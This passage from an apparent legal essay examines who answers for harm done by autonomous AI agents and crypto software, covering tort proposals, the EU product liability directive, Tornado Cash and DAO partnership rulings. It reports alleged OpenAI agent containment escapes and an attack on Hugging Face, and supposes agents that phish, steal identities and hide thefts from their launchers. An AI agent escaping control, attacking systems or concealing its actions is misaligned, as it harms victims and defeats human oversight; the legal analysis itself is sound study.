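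A victim would still have to show what the developer did wrong, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files. Under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule, seriously unlawful behaviour by the agent, or a breach of a clear safety expectation, would be enough to get the case to a jury. The jury would then be allowed, but not required, to find the developer careless without hearing from an expert. Courts already allow similar inferences from accidents that do not usually happen without carelessness. Lior gives Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light.

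The malfunction rule works best when one company supplied the whole agent. After the AIXBT theft, for example, a developer could have argued that its model worked correctly when it followed commands from the operators' own dashboard, and that the dashboard was the weak point. The victim would need evidence about each component to rebut this.

Liability may also make such evidence scarcer. Ramakrishnan warns that developers who fear lawsuits have reason not to investigate the harm their models cause, because their own findings could prove a plaintiff's case. They also gain from publishing a model for anyone to download, because the victim of a fraud carried out by a downloaded copy may never be able to identify the model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can keep logs that link the model to the fraud.

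### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts judging negligence ask too narrow a question. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI company ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. If the company ran the tests and a criminal then used the model for a huge internet scam, the company would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

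Weil would instead treat developing the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Developers would pay for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, however careful they had been. The law professor Ryan Calo tells Axios that courts are unlikely to accept this under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. The doctrine is also a poor fit for claims over money because it focuses on physical danger.

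A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, is better suited to agents that control their own money. Weil describes an agent that is told to start a profitable internet business and then sends phishing emails, steals identities and covers its tracks. The user could not reasonably have prevented or detected this. Under the bill, a victim could recover from the model's developer by proving that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the tort depends on a state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had the state of mind the court would infer in a person who behaved the same way.

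But the developer's liability under SB 358 depends on whether the launcher is innocent, not on whether the launcher can be found. If a launcher who should have foreseen harm sealed an agent's key and disappeared, the victim would have a good claim against the launcher, whom they cannot find, but could not use the bill against the developer. A legislature could fix this by making the developer answer whenever a careless launcher is out of reach, but developers would then be guaranteeing the debts of customers they may know nothing about.

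Weil's best-known proposal concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. Ordinary damages cannot deter a company from risking a loss that would bankrupt it many times over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would therefore add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. The extra award for each victim would be:

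D = (p × L) / N

Here p is the probability of catastrophe that the developer created, L is the average loss from such a catastrophe, and N is the number of victims in the smaller case. In Weil's example, an AI system deceives and pressures 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss was $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

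The extra damages in this example are 200 times the ordinary ones. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio will satisfy constitutional due process. Weil acknowledges this obstacle and notes that courts normally require malice or recklessness for such damages. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that small harms that reliably signal a risk of catastrophe may be hard to find, and that developers would get only a noisy signal about what to change. The size of the award depends almost entirely on p, and experts for the two sides could easily give estimates of p that differ by a factor of a thousand.

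The method also requires near misses to be much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten, they would probably be too weak.

Few losses from an agent's wallet would justify such damages. Lobstar Wilde's gift was a bookkeeping error, which is little sign of a coming catastrophe. The case for them would be stronger if an agent stole money and hid the theft from its launcher, because a more capable system could do much more harm by hiding its actions in the same way.

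Ramakrishnan objects that developers capture only part of the benefit their models bring to society, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage useful releases. Weil replies that governments should reward those benefits with subsidies and prizes, not by letting developers leave the people they harm uncompensated. Weil's reply is sound in principle, but courts would impose damages whether or not the legislature had provided the subsidies.

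### The European directive and lost crypto

The European Union has passed legislation settling much of what American courts are still debating. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The 1985 rules still govern older products, including agents already in use, unless a later change is substantial enough to create a new product.

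The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A company cannot exclude this liability by contract, and it owes no less if a criminal exploited a security flaw. If AIXBT's dashboard had been a defective commercial product and the damage had been of a kind the directive covers, its supplier could not have reduced its liability by blaming the intruder.

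Claimants also get help proving their case. A court must presume that a product was defective if it obviously malfunctioned, or if the defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered. In technically complex cases, claimants who face excessive difficulty need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm, without explaining how the AI works. Defendants can rebut these presumptions, and can generally avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect to anyone.

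Free and open-source software is exempt when its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a wallet library is not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the library into a commercial agent is liable for its defects. This leaves a gap when a hobbyist launches an agent assembled entirely from free and open-source components, because there may be no commercial manufacturer. If an exchange gave away a toolkit to attract paying customers, a court might well treat that as commercial activity.

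The directive does less for people who lose crypto. It compensates individuals for death and injury, damage to or destruction of property, and destruction or corruption of data. Its recitals (the explanations that precede the binding articles) state that purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability. Nothing in the text mentions cryptocurrency, so the outcome is likely to depend on how the money disappeared:

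- An agent sends tokens to the wrong address. The tokens still exist and the ledger records them correctly, so a court would probably see a financial loss. The owner could argue that losing tokens for good amounts to destruction of property, but would be stretching the word.
- An agent deletes the only copy of a private key. This destroys data, and the directive covers all material losses that result, which arguably include the coins that nobody can now spend. This is the owner's best case.
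- An agent reveals the key to a thief. The recitals distinguish data leaks from destruction, so the owner again seems to have only a financial loss.

Even in the best case, the directive excludes data that someone uses for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately, so a person who traded for a living would get no compensation for a deleted key.

The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, might have helped more of these people. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims under national law, and some national laws, such as France's, compensate purely financial loss. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims can still bring those national claims, but without the directive's help.

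The United States has no equivalent federal law. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers in federal court on principles drawn from product liability. According to Axios, federal legislation is moving slowly, and the main federal law on AI so far is the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

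### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' actions. In July, about 700 experimental agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026) describes the incidents as escapes from containment. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling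 its investigations.

OpenAI says California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a minor site relaying reports by the BBC and the Guardian. That may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but it also suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger.

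The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither requires the state to prove that OpenAI owed a particular victim a duty of care, so the suit avoids the main obstacle to a private negligence claim over financial loss. A victim of an agent's theft would have trouble bringing the same claims, because public nuisance claims belong mainly to governments, and the competition law lets private plaintiffs recover money the defendant took from them but not damages.

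The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer as a violation, but the orders to stop the practices would probably matter more.

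The case is also easy for the view that makers should answer for harm, because OpenAI built and launched the agents and ran them on its own systems. There was no absent launcher to blame. A ruling against OpenAI would show that a maker can answer for what its agents do during its own tests, but it would not settle whether OpenAI answers when a stranger connects one of its models to a wallet and leaves it running unattended.

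### Code that nobody controls

Tornado Cash is the best-known test of whether people answer for financial software that they can no longer stop. It is a service on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A customer deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH, into a smart contract that pools many people's deposits, and later uses a secret code to withdraw the same amount to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that the withdrawal matches some deposit without revealing which one, so observers cannot connect the new address to the one that made the deposit.

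Some people use Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency deposits to hide their source, for ordinary privacy, and thieves use it to launder money. In 2020 its founders gave up the power to change its pools, the smart contracts that hold the deposits, so the pools will accept deposits for as long as Ethereum runs. A federal appeals court later held that the Treasury could not sanction these contracts.

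In 2023, federal prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They accused Storm of helping criminals launder more than $1 billion. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting count and deadlocked on the other two, which carry up to 40 years in prison. Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla for an acquittal in September 2025. As of late August 2026 she had not ruled, and she had moved the retrial on the deadlocked counts to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

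Storm argues that a programmer who publishes a lawful tool does not answer for strangers who misuse it, especially if he never holds their money and cannot block a payment. His lawyers have pointed Failla to a 2026 Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music.

Prosecutors reply that Storm did much more than publish code. The founders kept running the website through which most customers reached the pools, and could have screened customers there. They knew that thieves, including North Korean hackers, were using the service, and they made millions of dollars from its token. On this account, the crime was running a business around the contracts. The founders could have shut that business down at any time, even though they could not stop the contracts. A Dutch court went further in 2024 and convicted Storm's colleague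 Alexey Pertsev of money laundering. It held that the service worked as its makers had designed it to, so they could not disown the results. Pertsev appealed.

Failla also heard the leading civil case, *Risley v. Uniswap*. Uniswap is a set of smart contracts that lets people trade tokens without a middleman. Buyers of fraudulent tokens could not identify the issuers, so they sued Uniswap Labs, which developed the software, along with its chief executive and investors. Failla dismissed the case in 2023, reasoning that people who write general-purpose code do not answer for a stranger's fraud, any more than the developer of a self-driving car answers for a passenger who uses it to rob a bank. An appeals court upheld her ruling on the federal securities claims in February 2025 and sent the state-law claims back to her.

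Yet in 2024 she refused to dismiss the charges against Storm. The decisions are compatible, because prosecutors alleged that Storm knew about the crimes and joined in a business that served the criminals, whereas the Uniswap plaintiffs were trying to hold a developer responsible for frauds that others had committed. Storm's case is also criminal, so a conviction would punish him but would not establish that the founders owe compensation to people whose stolen money went through the pools.

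The argument that strangers misused the product is weaker when an AI agent causes the harm. In *Risley*, human fraudsters chose to cheat the buyers. If an agent invents a fraud that its user never asked for, no stranger has misused anything, and the case looks more like a self-driving car running a red light. The developer can still argue that it had no duty to prevent financial loss, or that it was careful.

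Prosecutors' point about continued operation also applies to many AI agents. An agent may keep its key in sealed hardware but still send every request to a model on a company's servers. The company collects a fee for each request and can close the account, so once a victim has told it about a fraud, it can hardly claim to be powerless to act. A developer who published a model years ago can truthfully claim this if the model now runs inside the same sealed hardware as the key.

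Some members of Congress want to protect software developers who do not control other people's money. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would exempt them from having to register or get licensed as money transmitters. The House included a version of it in the CLARITY Act, a broader crypto bill it passed in July 2025. Another House bill, the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, would apply the crime Storm was convicted of only to people who control customers' funds. A senior Justice Department official said in August 2025 that writing code without ill intent is not a crime, though prosecutors in New York later asked to retry Storm.

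These bills concern licensing and criminal law, so they would not block a negligence or product claim. But they protect makers who lack control, and the maker of a sealed-key agent gives up control on purpose. A maker who kept the power to freeze an agent's wallet in an emergency could lose the exemption, depending on how the final text defined control, while one who built no such power would clearly keep it. Congress could avoid rewarding the more dangerous design by specifying that a power to pause payments, without any power to take the money, does not count as control.

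## The view that those who govern and profit answer: the record of DAO cases

Years before AI agents had wallets, some crypto founders argued that nobody ran their businesses. They had set up decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, in which a group runs a shared fund or service through smart contracts and token votes. A typical DAO has no directors or office and isn't registered as a company. Anyone who buys its governance token can propose changes or vote on them, and more tokens give more votes.

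The argument for making these people answer rests on an old rule of partnership law. When two or more persons run a business for profit as co-owners without forming a company, American law presumes that they are a general partnership, even if they never meant to form one. Each partner owes all of the partnership's debts, so a victim can collect the full amount from any partner who can pay. The victim has to prove that the partnership owes the debt, but not that the partner was careless. Applied to AI agents, the rule could reach people who steer an agent and share its earnings, even if they neither built nor launched it.

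### The SEC's report on The DAO

The first large DAO, named The DAO, sold tokens in 2016 for about 12 million ETH, then worth roughly $150 million. Buyers expected to vote on which projects to fund and to share the returns. Before The DAO had funded anything, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and diverted about a third of the money. The theft led the Ethereum network to roll back its history.

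In July 2017, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investments, concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities and warned that "virtual" organizations have to follow federal securities law when they sell digital assets (SEC, 2017). It brought no charges, so no court tested the conclusion and nobody paid.

An investment is generally a security if its buyers expect to profit from other people's efforts. The SEC found that The DAO's holders depended on the company that had created it, on that company's founders, and on "curators" who decided which proposals reached a vote. The holders were scattered and used pseudonyms, so their votes gave them little control. People were therefore doing the work, even though the organization called itself autonomous. But the same reasoning made ordinary token holders look like investors whom the law protects, rather than owners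 who are liable for the business's debts. Later cases had to decide which holders were investors and which were owners.

### The founders who gave it all to the community

bZx was a set of smart contracts through which traders used borrowed money to bet on the prices of cryptocurrencies. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran it through a Delaware company, bZeroX LLC, which had collected roughly $550,000 in fees by August 2021. They held administrator keys that let them change the contracts, suspend trading and move the funds inside, and they used these keys several times to pause the service after reported thefts.

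On about 23 August 2021, the company handed the keys to a new bZx DAO, which holders of the BZRX token controlled by vote. Kistner told customers on a public call that when regulators asked the founders to comply, the founders would be unable to do anything, "because we've given it all to the community." The DAO renamed itself Ooki DAO that December.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, settled with the company and both founders in September 2022. Its order, *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner* (CFTC, 2022), treats the periods before and after the transfer differently. For the period before, it holds the founders liable because they controlled a company that ran an unregistered trading platform and did not check its customers' identities. The law on commodities trading holds people who control a company liable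 for its violations, so the LLC did not protect the founders.

After the transfer there was no company, so the CFTC relied on a different theory. It called the DAO an unincorporated association, meaning a voluntary group without a charter that pursues a common objective. It reasoned that a token holder who votes has joined the association, and that members of a for-profit association owe its debts, much as partners do. Bean and Kistner had voted, so the CFTC held them liable for what the DAO did.

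The founders had also stayed involved by continuing to promote the service and, the day after the transfer, proposing a budget for marketing, development and legal costs. The token holders approved the budget, and the treasury paid part of it. When it announced the case, the CFTC (2022) said that the DAO ran the service exactly as the company had, although the founders had presented the change as making it enforcement-proof.

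Bean, Kistner and the company agreed to pay $250,000, and the founders agreed to stop taking part in the DAO. They neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order therefore records the CFTC's theory of membership, which no judge had to approve.

CFTC Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger rejected the agency's rule that a DAO's members are liable for its violations. Mersinger's *Dissenting Statement* (2022) on the enforcement actions against bZeroX and Ooki DAO accepted the charges for the period when a company ran the business, and agreed that a DAO can break the law. But the commodities statute allows one person to be punished for another's violation only if that person controlled the violator, knowingly helped, or had the violator acting on their behalf, and membership alone meets none of these conditions. Mersinger pointed out that the CFTC had taken its rule from two contract disputes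 and a case about a broken leg, all between private parties.

Mersinger also described two token holders, A and B. A votes once, on a proposal unrelated to trading rules, and B does not vote. Under the CFTC's theory, A can face federal penalties for everything the DAO does wrong, but B cannot, so it is safest for holders never to vote, even for a proposal to start obeying the law.

Mersinger argues that the CFTC should have charged the founders with aiding and abetting, since they knew what the DAO was doing and deliberately helped. That charge would have produced the same result against Bean and Kistner with a stronger legal basis. It would do less for a theft victim whose loss came from carelessness, because aiding and abetting requires knowing assistance. Mersinger's main objection also doesn't apply to that victim, who is a private party relying on state partnership law for the kind of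 dispute it developed to settle.

### Serving papers on a chat box

The CFTC sued Ooki DAO itself on the day it announced the settlement. A lawsuit cannot proceed until the plaintiff formally delivers the complaint to the defendant, and the CFTC could find nobody to accept it. According to Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, the CFTC asked to post the papers in the help chat box on the DAO's website and in an online forum, and Judge William Orrick agreed.

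Four outside groups filed briefs. They included Paradigm and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and a later plaintiff sued both as partners in a different DAO. After a hearing in December 2022, Orrick found that Ooki DAO knew about the case. He still told the CFTC to serve at least one token holder as well, and specified Bean and Kistner, according to Willkie's *CFTC Brings First of Its Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023). On 20 December he ruled that service was complete and that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association.

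The judge therefore wanted the papers to reach a known person as well as the chat box. The CFTC could identify two because the founders had just settled with it. Someone suing over an agent with an anonymous launcher and no token holders might have only a ledger address to send the papers to.

Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO, probably because anyone who did would have identified themselves as a member, and perhaps as personally liable for its debts. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the asset manager Grayscale, gives this explanation in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. Making members liable thus gives them a reason to stay out of court, so the plaintiff wins easily but has nobody to collect from.

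Orrick entered a default judgment on 8 June 2023. Because the DAO had not defended itself, he only had to decide whether the facts the CFTC alleged would amount to a violation if they were true. He found that the agency had adequately alleged that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which the commodities statute covers, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*. The ruling binds no other judge, and it carries little weight as precedent because no lawyer for the DAO tested the evidence and only the outside groups argued the other side.

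The judgment, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. It permanently banned the DAO from trading in markets the CFTC regulates and from registering with the agency. The DAO also had to take down the web pages where it offered its service. Any American web host or domain registrar that received notice of the order had to remove the pages it controlled, preserve records, and tell the CFTC about any other Ooki websites.

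The website order was the most practical part, because web hosts have offices and comply with court orders. But it didn't cover the smart contracts on the blockchain. Taking down a website cuts off most ordinary customers, but anyone with the skill to send instructions directly to the contracts can still do so for as long as the contracts accept them.

*Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023) describes the decision as a wake-up call for anyone hoping to escape the law by adopting a DAO structure. But the judgment does not name any person who has to pay the $643,542, and there appears to be no public report that anyone has paid it. Bean and Kistner had already settled the charges against them. The CFTC's theory would allow it to pursue other voters, but it would have to identify and sue them. Under the partnership law of most states, a creditor cannot take a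 partner's own property without judgments against both the partner and the partnership.

DAOs have agreed to pay when their founders stayed and negotiated. In December 2023, BarnBridge DAO agreed to give up nearly $1.5 million to settle SEC charges over unregistered securities, and its two founders agreed to penalties of $125,000 each. In September 2024, Mango DAO and two related companies agreed to pay the SEC a total of nearly $700,000. These cases were also settled, so they set no legal precedent, but they suggest that money can be recovered from a DAO's treasury as long as identifiable people can direct it and have their own reasons to settle.

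### Sarcuni: the theft victims sue

About ten weeks after the founders gave bZx to its token holders, one of its developers opened an emailed Word document. Malware hidden in the document let the attacker get the developer's private key. That key gave access to all customer funds on two of the three blockchains bZx used, and the attacker took about $55 million.

The DAO voted to compensate the victims. Those who had lost BZRX tokens would get replacements, and others would get "debt tokens" that the DAO would gradually buy back. The victims estimated that full repayment would take thousands of years.

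Nineteen customers sued the DAO, its founders, their companies and two investors for negligence. The customers had lost $1.7 million in total, with individual losses between $800 and $450,000. In March 2023, Judge Larry Burns ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

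In his ruling, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2023), he first had to address the economic loss rule, since the customers had lost only money. California makes an exception when the parties have a "special relationship". To decide whether one exists, courts consider whether the transaction was meant to affect the plaintiff, how foreseeable the harm was, how certain the injury is, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how blameworthy that conduct was, and whether liability would help prevent future harm.

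Burns found that all six factors favored the customers. The service was intended for them. Attackers had already hit bZx three times in 2020, at least once through a deceptive email, and the site had told users not to worry about theft. The defendants argued that bZx was "non-custodial", meaning that customers kept control of their own assets. Burns gave this no weight, because one developer's key had given access to everything. The defendants also relied on terms of use, but Burns held that the customers had not agreed to them, because the link was in small print at the bottom of the homepage, below at least eighteen other links.

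This part of the ruling would help the customers of an AI agent that handles their money. A company would have trouble arguing that its agent is non-custodial if a stolen password or a crashed session can empty every customer's account. The exception would not help a stranger whom the agent defrauds, since it depends on the defendant's relationship with the people it serves.

The plaintiffs alleged that token holders could propose and vote on changes, spend the treasury on staff, and distribute it among themselves. Burns held that these allegations were enough to describe a partnership. The defendants objected that unlimited liability for every token holder would be a radical expansion of the law. Burns disagreed, noting that the founders could have registered a company with limited liability and chose not to, and he quoted Kistner's remark about the community. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds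 DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* observes that Burns was especially critical of that remark, so he might have been more patient with a DAO whose founders had said nothing about regulators.

Burns then adopted the broadest test of membership in any of these cases, treating anyone who held a BZRX token as a partner. Applied to the defendants, it had some odd results:

- Kistner stayed in the case, because the plaintiffs alleged that he took part in decisions, which only token holders could do.
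- Bean was plausibly a partner for the same reason, but Burns dismissed him because the plaintiffs had not shown enough of a connection between him and California.
- Two investors, Hashed International and AGE Crypto, stayed in despite denying that they had ever held the tokens. They had offered no evidence, and Burns left the question to a later stage.
- Leveragebox, the founders' company, had operated the trading platform at the time of the theft. Burns dismissed it because the plaintiffs did not allege that it held tokens, helped manage the DAO or shared its profits.

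A test based on holding tokens can also make victims liable. bZx gave BZRX tokens to customers who lent it money, so some of those who lost their savings were arguably partners in the business. The defendants made this point, and Burns replied that the complaint did not clearly show that the nineteen plaintiffs held any tokens. If they did, they could in theory owe damages to the other victims.

The ruling let the case go forward but did not establish that anyone had been careless or that any defendant was a partner.

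### Lido: more than software

Lido lets people earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum network. It pools customers' ETH to make the deposits that Ethereum requires from those who confirm new transactions, then passes on 90 percent of the rewards to customers. The firms that confirm the transactions and Lido DAO split the remaining 10 percent equally. According to the complaint against it, Lido had more than $30 billion on deposit, which would bring the DAO about $50 million a year.

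Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's LDO tokens on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. He sued Lido DAO for selling securities without registering them. One of its three founders lived in Cyprus, another lived in Australia's Cocos Islands, and the third's whereabouts were unknown. So Samuels also sued four American investment firms that had bought LDO in bulk, arguing that they were partners in the DAO and therefore liable for its debts.

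Lido DAO did not respond. After the court allowed Samuels to serve it by other means, a company called Dolphin CL appeared in the case and argued that nobody runs a DAO. It said Lido was a set of programs on Ethereum that anyone could copy, nobody owned, and nobody could sue.

Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* in November 2024, writing that the acts in the complaint were "the actions of an entity run by people" (Chhabria, 2024). Lido's token holders voted, its treasury kept a share of the rewards, and it employed more than 70 people. Dolphin answered that the votes were only polls and that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity. Chhabria found the second point circular. He also observed that Samuels was suing the people who used the code to run one particular business, not the code itself, which anyone could copy. He remarked that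 the four investors lacked "the audacity" to join Dolphin's argument.

They argued instead that Lido did not work like a partnership, because in California a new partner normally needs the consent of all the others, while anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria answered that partners can change such rules by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that the founders must have agreed to drop the consent requirement when they designed the token. Samuels also did not have to show that the partners had agreed to split profits, only that they ran a business together in the hope of making money.

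Chhabria then considered the investors one at a time:

- **Paradigm** had bought 100 million LDO, a tenth of the total. An outside firm credited it with guiding Lido's development, and Lido's website said that it wrote and checked code. It stayed in the case.
- **Andreessen Horowitz** had paid $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance. It stayed in.
- **Dragonfly** had paid $25 million, then used its votes to help approve a sale of more tokens to itself, adding that it looked forward to a more active role. Chhabria thought this a closer call but kept it in.
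- **Robot Ventures** had taken part in a purchase of 30 million LDO. The complaint did not say that it had voted, advised or planned to, so Chhabria dismissed it, though Samuels could bring it back if evidence of a role emerged.

Investing money was not enough to make someone a partner in this case. Samuels argued that the partners were those able to take a meaningful part in running the business, and Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) notes that the court relied chiefly on that argument. But Chhabria wrote that the evidence might still show a narrower partnership, of the founders alone, or a broader one that included everyone who had ever voted or held a token.

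Like Burns, Chhabria was ruling on motions to dismiss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains that he left the membership question to a later stage, when the court would have a full record of evidence. No later ruling appears to have settled it. The three firms have so far lost only the chance to end the case early, but that still matters because defendants facing years of litigation often prefer to settle.

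### Who counts as a member

The three attempts to define membership produce different results for the same people. Each entry below shows whether the person would be liable for the DAO's debts under that definition.

| Person | CFTC: has voted | Sarcuni: holds a token | Lido: can take a meaningful part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large investor who votes and advises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large investor who only holds | Not shown | Yes | Unclear; Robot Ventures got out |
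| Small holder who voted once | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Small holder who never votes | Not shown | Yes | No |
| Paid developer without tokens | No | No | Probably not |

The entries reading "not shown" reflect the CFTC's wording. It called voting an unambiguous way to join and did not rule out others.

The Lido test fits the purpose of partnership law best. Partners owe a business's debts because they can influence how it is run and stand to gain from it, and a person with 132 tokens out of a billion has no real influence. The Lido test is also the hardest to apply in advance. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, doubts that anyone can say how a big investor's voice in governance differs in kind from everyone else's. The CFTC's test is easy to apply, but it makes someone who voted once as liable as someone who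 managed the DAO for years.

The judges agreed more about which facts defeat the claim that nobody is in charge. They looked for people who voted, hired staff, spent a treasury, or stood to take the revenue. All the DAOs in these cases had such people and plenty of records of what they did. In bZx's case, the regulator and the judge could also quote a founder describing the plan.

### Applying the rule to an agent

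Suppose 200 people hold tokens in a trading agent. They vote on which markets it enters, how much it may risk and when to replace its model, and they divide its profits every month. A court that followed Chhabria could easily call the largest holders partners, because they are running a business through software. The software chooses each trade, but they chose the software and keep the money it makes. An outsider wronged by the agent could sue any of those partners for the full loss.

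The outsider would still have to show that the agent's conduct was a wrong for which the business is liable, because partnership law only determines who pays a debt the business already owes. This was fairly easy in the Ooki and Lido cases, since failing to register is a violation whether or not anyone was careless. But if the agent makes a false claim that none of the 200 knew about, the outsider has the same difficulty as someone suing a lone launcher, because no human intended to deceive.

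Most agent tokens today are different. People who bought GOAT or LOBSTAR got a meme coin, with no vote over the agent and no claim on its income. They resemble the passive buyers in the SEC's report more than the investors in Lido, and they would not be partners even under the Sarcuni ruling, whose reasoning depended on voting rights. The council that reportedly shares control of Truth Terminal's wallet is closer to being a partnership, since its consent decides how the money moves. But a partnership requires a for-profit business, and members of a nonprofit group do not owe its debts merely because they belong to it.

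A partnership requires at least two persons, and an AI is not a legal person, no matter how much of the work it does or how much of the earnings it keeps in its wallet. Someone who launches an agent alone therefore has no partner. For example, Pash could not have been in partnership with the agent Lobstar Wilde. The launcher can be liable only directly, for carelessness or under a contract.

The position changes if a second person shares in the agent's earnings. California presumes that anyone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner in it, with exceptions for wages, rent and debt repayments. If a friend puts up half of an agent's first funds in return for half of its earnings, and the friend and the launcher discuss what it should trade, they have probably formed a partnership without realizing it. The friend may then be liable for the whole of a loss that the launcher caused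 by carelessly restarting the agent. This can be the doctrine's most useful result for a victim, because the friend is often easier to find than a launcher known only by a username.

The doctrine fails when nobody runs the agent. A sealed-key agent might have no governance token, pay no one, hire no one and spend its income on computing. Dolphin's description of Lido, which was false on the facts alleged in that case, would be accurate for this agent. A plaintiff who asked for records of votes, salaries and dividends would find none, so a court could not give Chhabria's answer that people ran the business.

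Such a plaintiff would have to look back to the launch. If several people planned the agent together and expected to profit, they may have been partners then. But a partner who leaves is generally liable for debts that arose before leaving and for only a limited class of later ones, so people who left years before the agent did any harm would have a reasonable defence. That defence would be weaker if the agent still sends them money, because anyone who regularly receives a share of an agent's profits has trouble claiming to have no part in the business, and the public ledger shows every payment.

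Founders can therefore keep a say in the agent and a share of its income, which gives courts a basis for treating them as partners, or they can give up both if they want to escape liability. The bZx founders tried to avoid this choice, and few people who build a profitable business want to give up both.

### The voter with fifty dollars of tokens

Many people in crypto regard these rulings as a threat to anyone who participates in a DAO. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* quotes Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, as saying that any participation, "even posting in a forum", could make a member liable for what others do. Jennings' employer was one of the defendants, and the ruling is narrower than he suggests. Chhabria accepted that holding LDO did not automatically make someone a partner, and he dismissed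 the claims against an investor that had only bought tokens. But he left open the possibility that everyone who had voted was a partner, in which case a person with $50 of bZx tokens and one vote could owe $55 million.

Goldman adds that people who buy tokens later would take on potentially limitless liability for things the DAO did before they arrived. But under California's partnership statute, as in most states, new partners are not personally liable for debts the partnership incurred before they joined. They can lose what they paid for their tokens to those earlier debts, but not their other assets. Goldman's concern does apply to debts that arise after they join.

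Another reply is that a partner who pays more than their share can recover the excess from the others. Chhabria pointed this out to the investment firms, which can afford lawyers and know who some of the other large holders are. This right is of little use to a small voter, who would have to pay first and then seek repayment from thousands of people known only by pseudonyms.

Goldman's own answer, and in effect Burns's, is that the founders should have registered a company, whose owners do not normally owe its debts. Several states have since passed statutes that let DAOs do so. That answer is fair to Kistner, who made the decision, but less fair to someone who bought a few tokens afterwards and could not have registered anything alone.

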